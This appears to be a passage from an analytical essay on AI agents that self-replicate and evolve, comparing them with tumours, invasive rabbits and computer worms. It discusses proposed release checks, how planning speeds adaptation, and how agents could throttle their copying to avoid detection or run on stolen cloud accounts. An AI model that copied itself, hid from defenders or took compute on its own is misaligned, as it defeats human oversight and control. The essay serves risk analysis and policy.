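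They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, model merges and other components. Before release, a developer would have to show that the agent cannot obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and that people can revoke every variant. These requirements are meant to establish whether a system can "become a lineage", which tests of a single model's ability don't show.

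Systems that look equally alarming can have different properties on the checklist. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes on varied code and selects among the results, but its agents can't reproduce outside the experiment. Guan and colleagues built a prototype worm that copied itself across a network, but they didn't show that some variants displaced others. A system with all five properties would deserve more concern than either.

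But most of these thresholds are yes-or-no conditions, and two systems could have the same five properties but very different values of R. Regulators would also need to measure how many copies an agent makes, how long they last and how reliably changes pass to later copies. Records of descent would help measure how reliably changes are passed on, but only for developers who keep them, and an operator who wanted an agent to escape would have no reason to keep them.

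### What foresight changes

Unlike tumours, rabbits and computer worms, an AI agent can plan at least some of its actions. People who judge the danger by these precedents could therefore underestimate it in some respects and overestimate it in others.

Planning could make adaptation much faster. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao model a population whose environment has two possible states. In each generation, only the individuals that chose the action suited to the current state reproduce. If one state occurs 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest over the long run when 60% of its members choose the action suited to that state, because some members then reproduce whichever state occurs.

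In the example, this best share rises suddenly from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new behaviour. The table shows how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth caused by the old behaviour.

| Type of evolution | What changes behaviour | Average number of generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-adapted lineage leaves more offspring | 145 |
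| Lamarckian | The rest also learn, closing 10% of the gap each generation, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, they also try one change, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

If the agents try ten changes per generation and keep the best, the time falls to 3.9 generations. Unlike learning, Darwinian evolution also needs some well-adapted individuals to begin with. In this example, making them ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, and without them the population can't adapt.

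The model probably exaggerates the advantage of planning, because it assumes that every attempted change is in the right direction and that an evaluator always identifies the best one. A generation that includes learning and testing may also take longer. But if agents can judge which changes help them spread, they could probably adapt faster than tumours and invasive species do.

Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator with the wrong target, for example 50% when the best share is 60%. The agents settle at 50% and keep losing about a quarter as much growth as they did at the start. Trying more changes only gets them there sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the well-adapted lineage still leaves more offspring. But in an open environment, this correction would favour whatever spreads best, which may not be what people want.

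Agents could also share improvements. In the earlier resistance example, the population took about 34 generations to regrow from one resistant copy. If that copy could send its method to the others, they might all become resistant before the control removed them. Bacteria can share resistance genes, but resistance in a tumour spreads mostly as resistant cells multiply. Although heavy sharing doesn't make a population easier to control, Boudry and Friederich point out that it makes natural selection a poorer description of the process, because lines of descent become tangled.

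An agent that can plan might also limit its use of a machine to keep the machine running. A tumour kills the body it depends on because its cells can't foresee that outcome, so each copy of an agent may do less damage than the comparison with tumours suggests. But the same restraint could help the agent avoid detection and last longer. The Morris worm drew attention by overloading machines. An agent that noticed the overload could make fewer copies or wait, so it could probably hide better than worms have.

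Defenders against AI agents can plan too. They can patch software, share warnings and use AI to look for intruders, whereas the birds on Guam had no way to organise against the snake. Precedents such as animals on a remote island or tumours in untreated patients therefore overstate the danger. The worm records already include defenders who planned, so they overstate it in this way only where AI makes defence faster or better than it was.

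Boudry and Friederich take the argument about foresight further by asking why a superintelligent AI would submit to blind evolution when it could design its own successors. If it did design them, the precedents would be a poor guide, and the danger would depend on what the AI was trying to achieve. But planning by individual agents doesn't stop selection among them. If only some agents decide to copy themselves, most later agents will descend from those. Only a shared limit on copying that the agents could enforce would prevent this.

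### Hardware, exact copying and detection

Capable AI agents are much larger than computer worms. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a model's weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. Kimi K3's weights alone take up about four billion times as much space as the Slammer worm. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than three hours, and the new machine would still need data-centre chips to run the model. A large model that had to copy its own weights would therefore spread far more slowly than Slammer or Code Red did.

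This limit is weaker for small models, and for agents that copy only their text and use a model running elsewhere. Crawley and Tanaka cite a 2024 report by the security company Sysdig on "LLMjacking", an attack that used stolen cloud credentials. Agents with stolen accounts wouldn't need their own chips, but the company that runs the model could close the accounts.

Software's exact copying differs less from biological copying than it may seem. Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one lasting error per ten billion DNA letters copied. Living things keep varying because they copy so many letters, while software usually varies only if a person or program changes it. Exact copies also share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one should stop the others. Hendrycks suggests that an agent might avoid this by making varied copies, but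 copies that differed only in their instructions would all depend on the same model and might share its weaknesses.

Machines also depend on people for power, chips and repairs. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers can't succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, bturtel answers this kind of objection by pointing out that parasites use hosts they did not build. A dependent replicator can therefore spread and do harm, but its dependence is still a reason to doubt that agents could dominate permanently, since agents that destroyed the power supply would stop running.

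People can use this dependence to stop agents only if they can cut off the supply without doing themselves too much harm. Hendrycks compares people's dependence on AI agents to their dependence on the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure.

A large model is hard to hide because it uses so much computing power, and someone has to pay for it. Boudry grants that some feral AI systems might steal computing time unnoticed, but expects them to face a constant battle with security companies. Small models, or agents using many stolen accounts, would be harder to spot. Neither Air and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested how long they could remain hidden, so there is little evidence on this. Conficker showed that finding an infection doesn't guarantee its removal.

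### What an analogy can establish

Tumours, rabbits and the Slammer worm are each enough to refute the claim that a replicator must intend to spread before it can do great damage. But writers chose these cases because they spread out of control, so the cases can't show how often replicators do so.

To estimate how often runaway spread occurs, researchers also need to count the failures, such as rabbit importations that did not lead to an invasion and mutant clones that never became cancers. Nobody has counted the worms that infected a few machines and died out. Even a complete count would only give the frequency for rabbits or worms, and AI agents differ from both in ways that could raise or lower it.

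The reassuring comparisons have the same weakness. Aviation and nuclear power are technologies that became safer, and dogs are a species that people succeeded in domesticating. Boudry's example of cigarettes supports the opposite conclusion, since competing companies made them more addictive. Each side can find precedents that suit its conclusion, and adding more doesn't settle which ones AI agents resemble.

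Similar cases with different outcomes are more useful because they help identify what caused the difference. Examples include Australia's successive rabbit introductions, the different mutant clones in the oesophagus, and the two versions of Code Red, which differed only in how they chose addresses. Knowing that both versions were worms would not have helped anyone predict which would cause the global outbreak.
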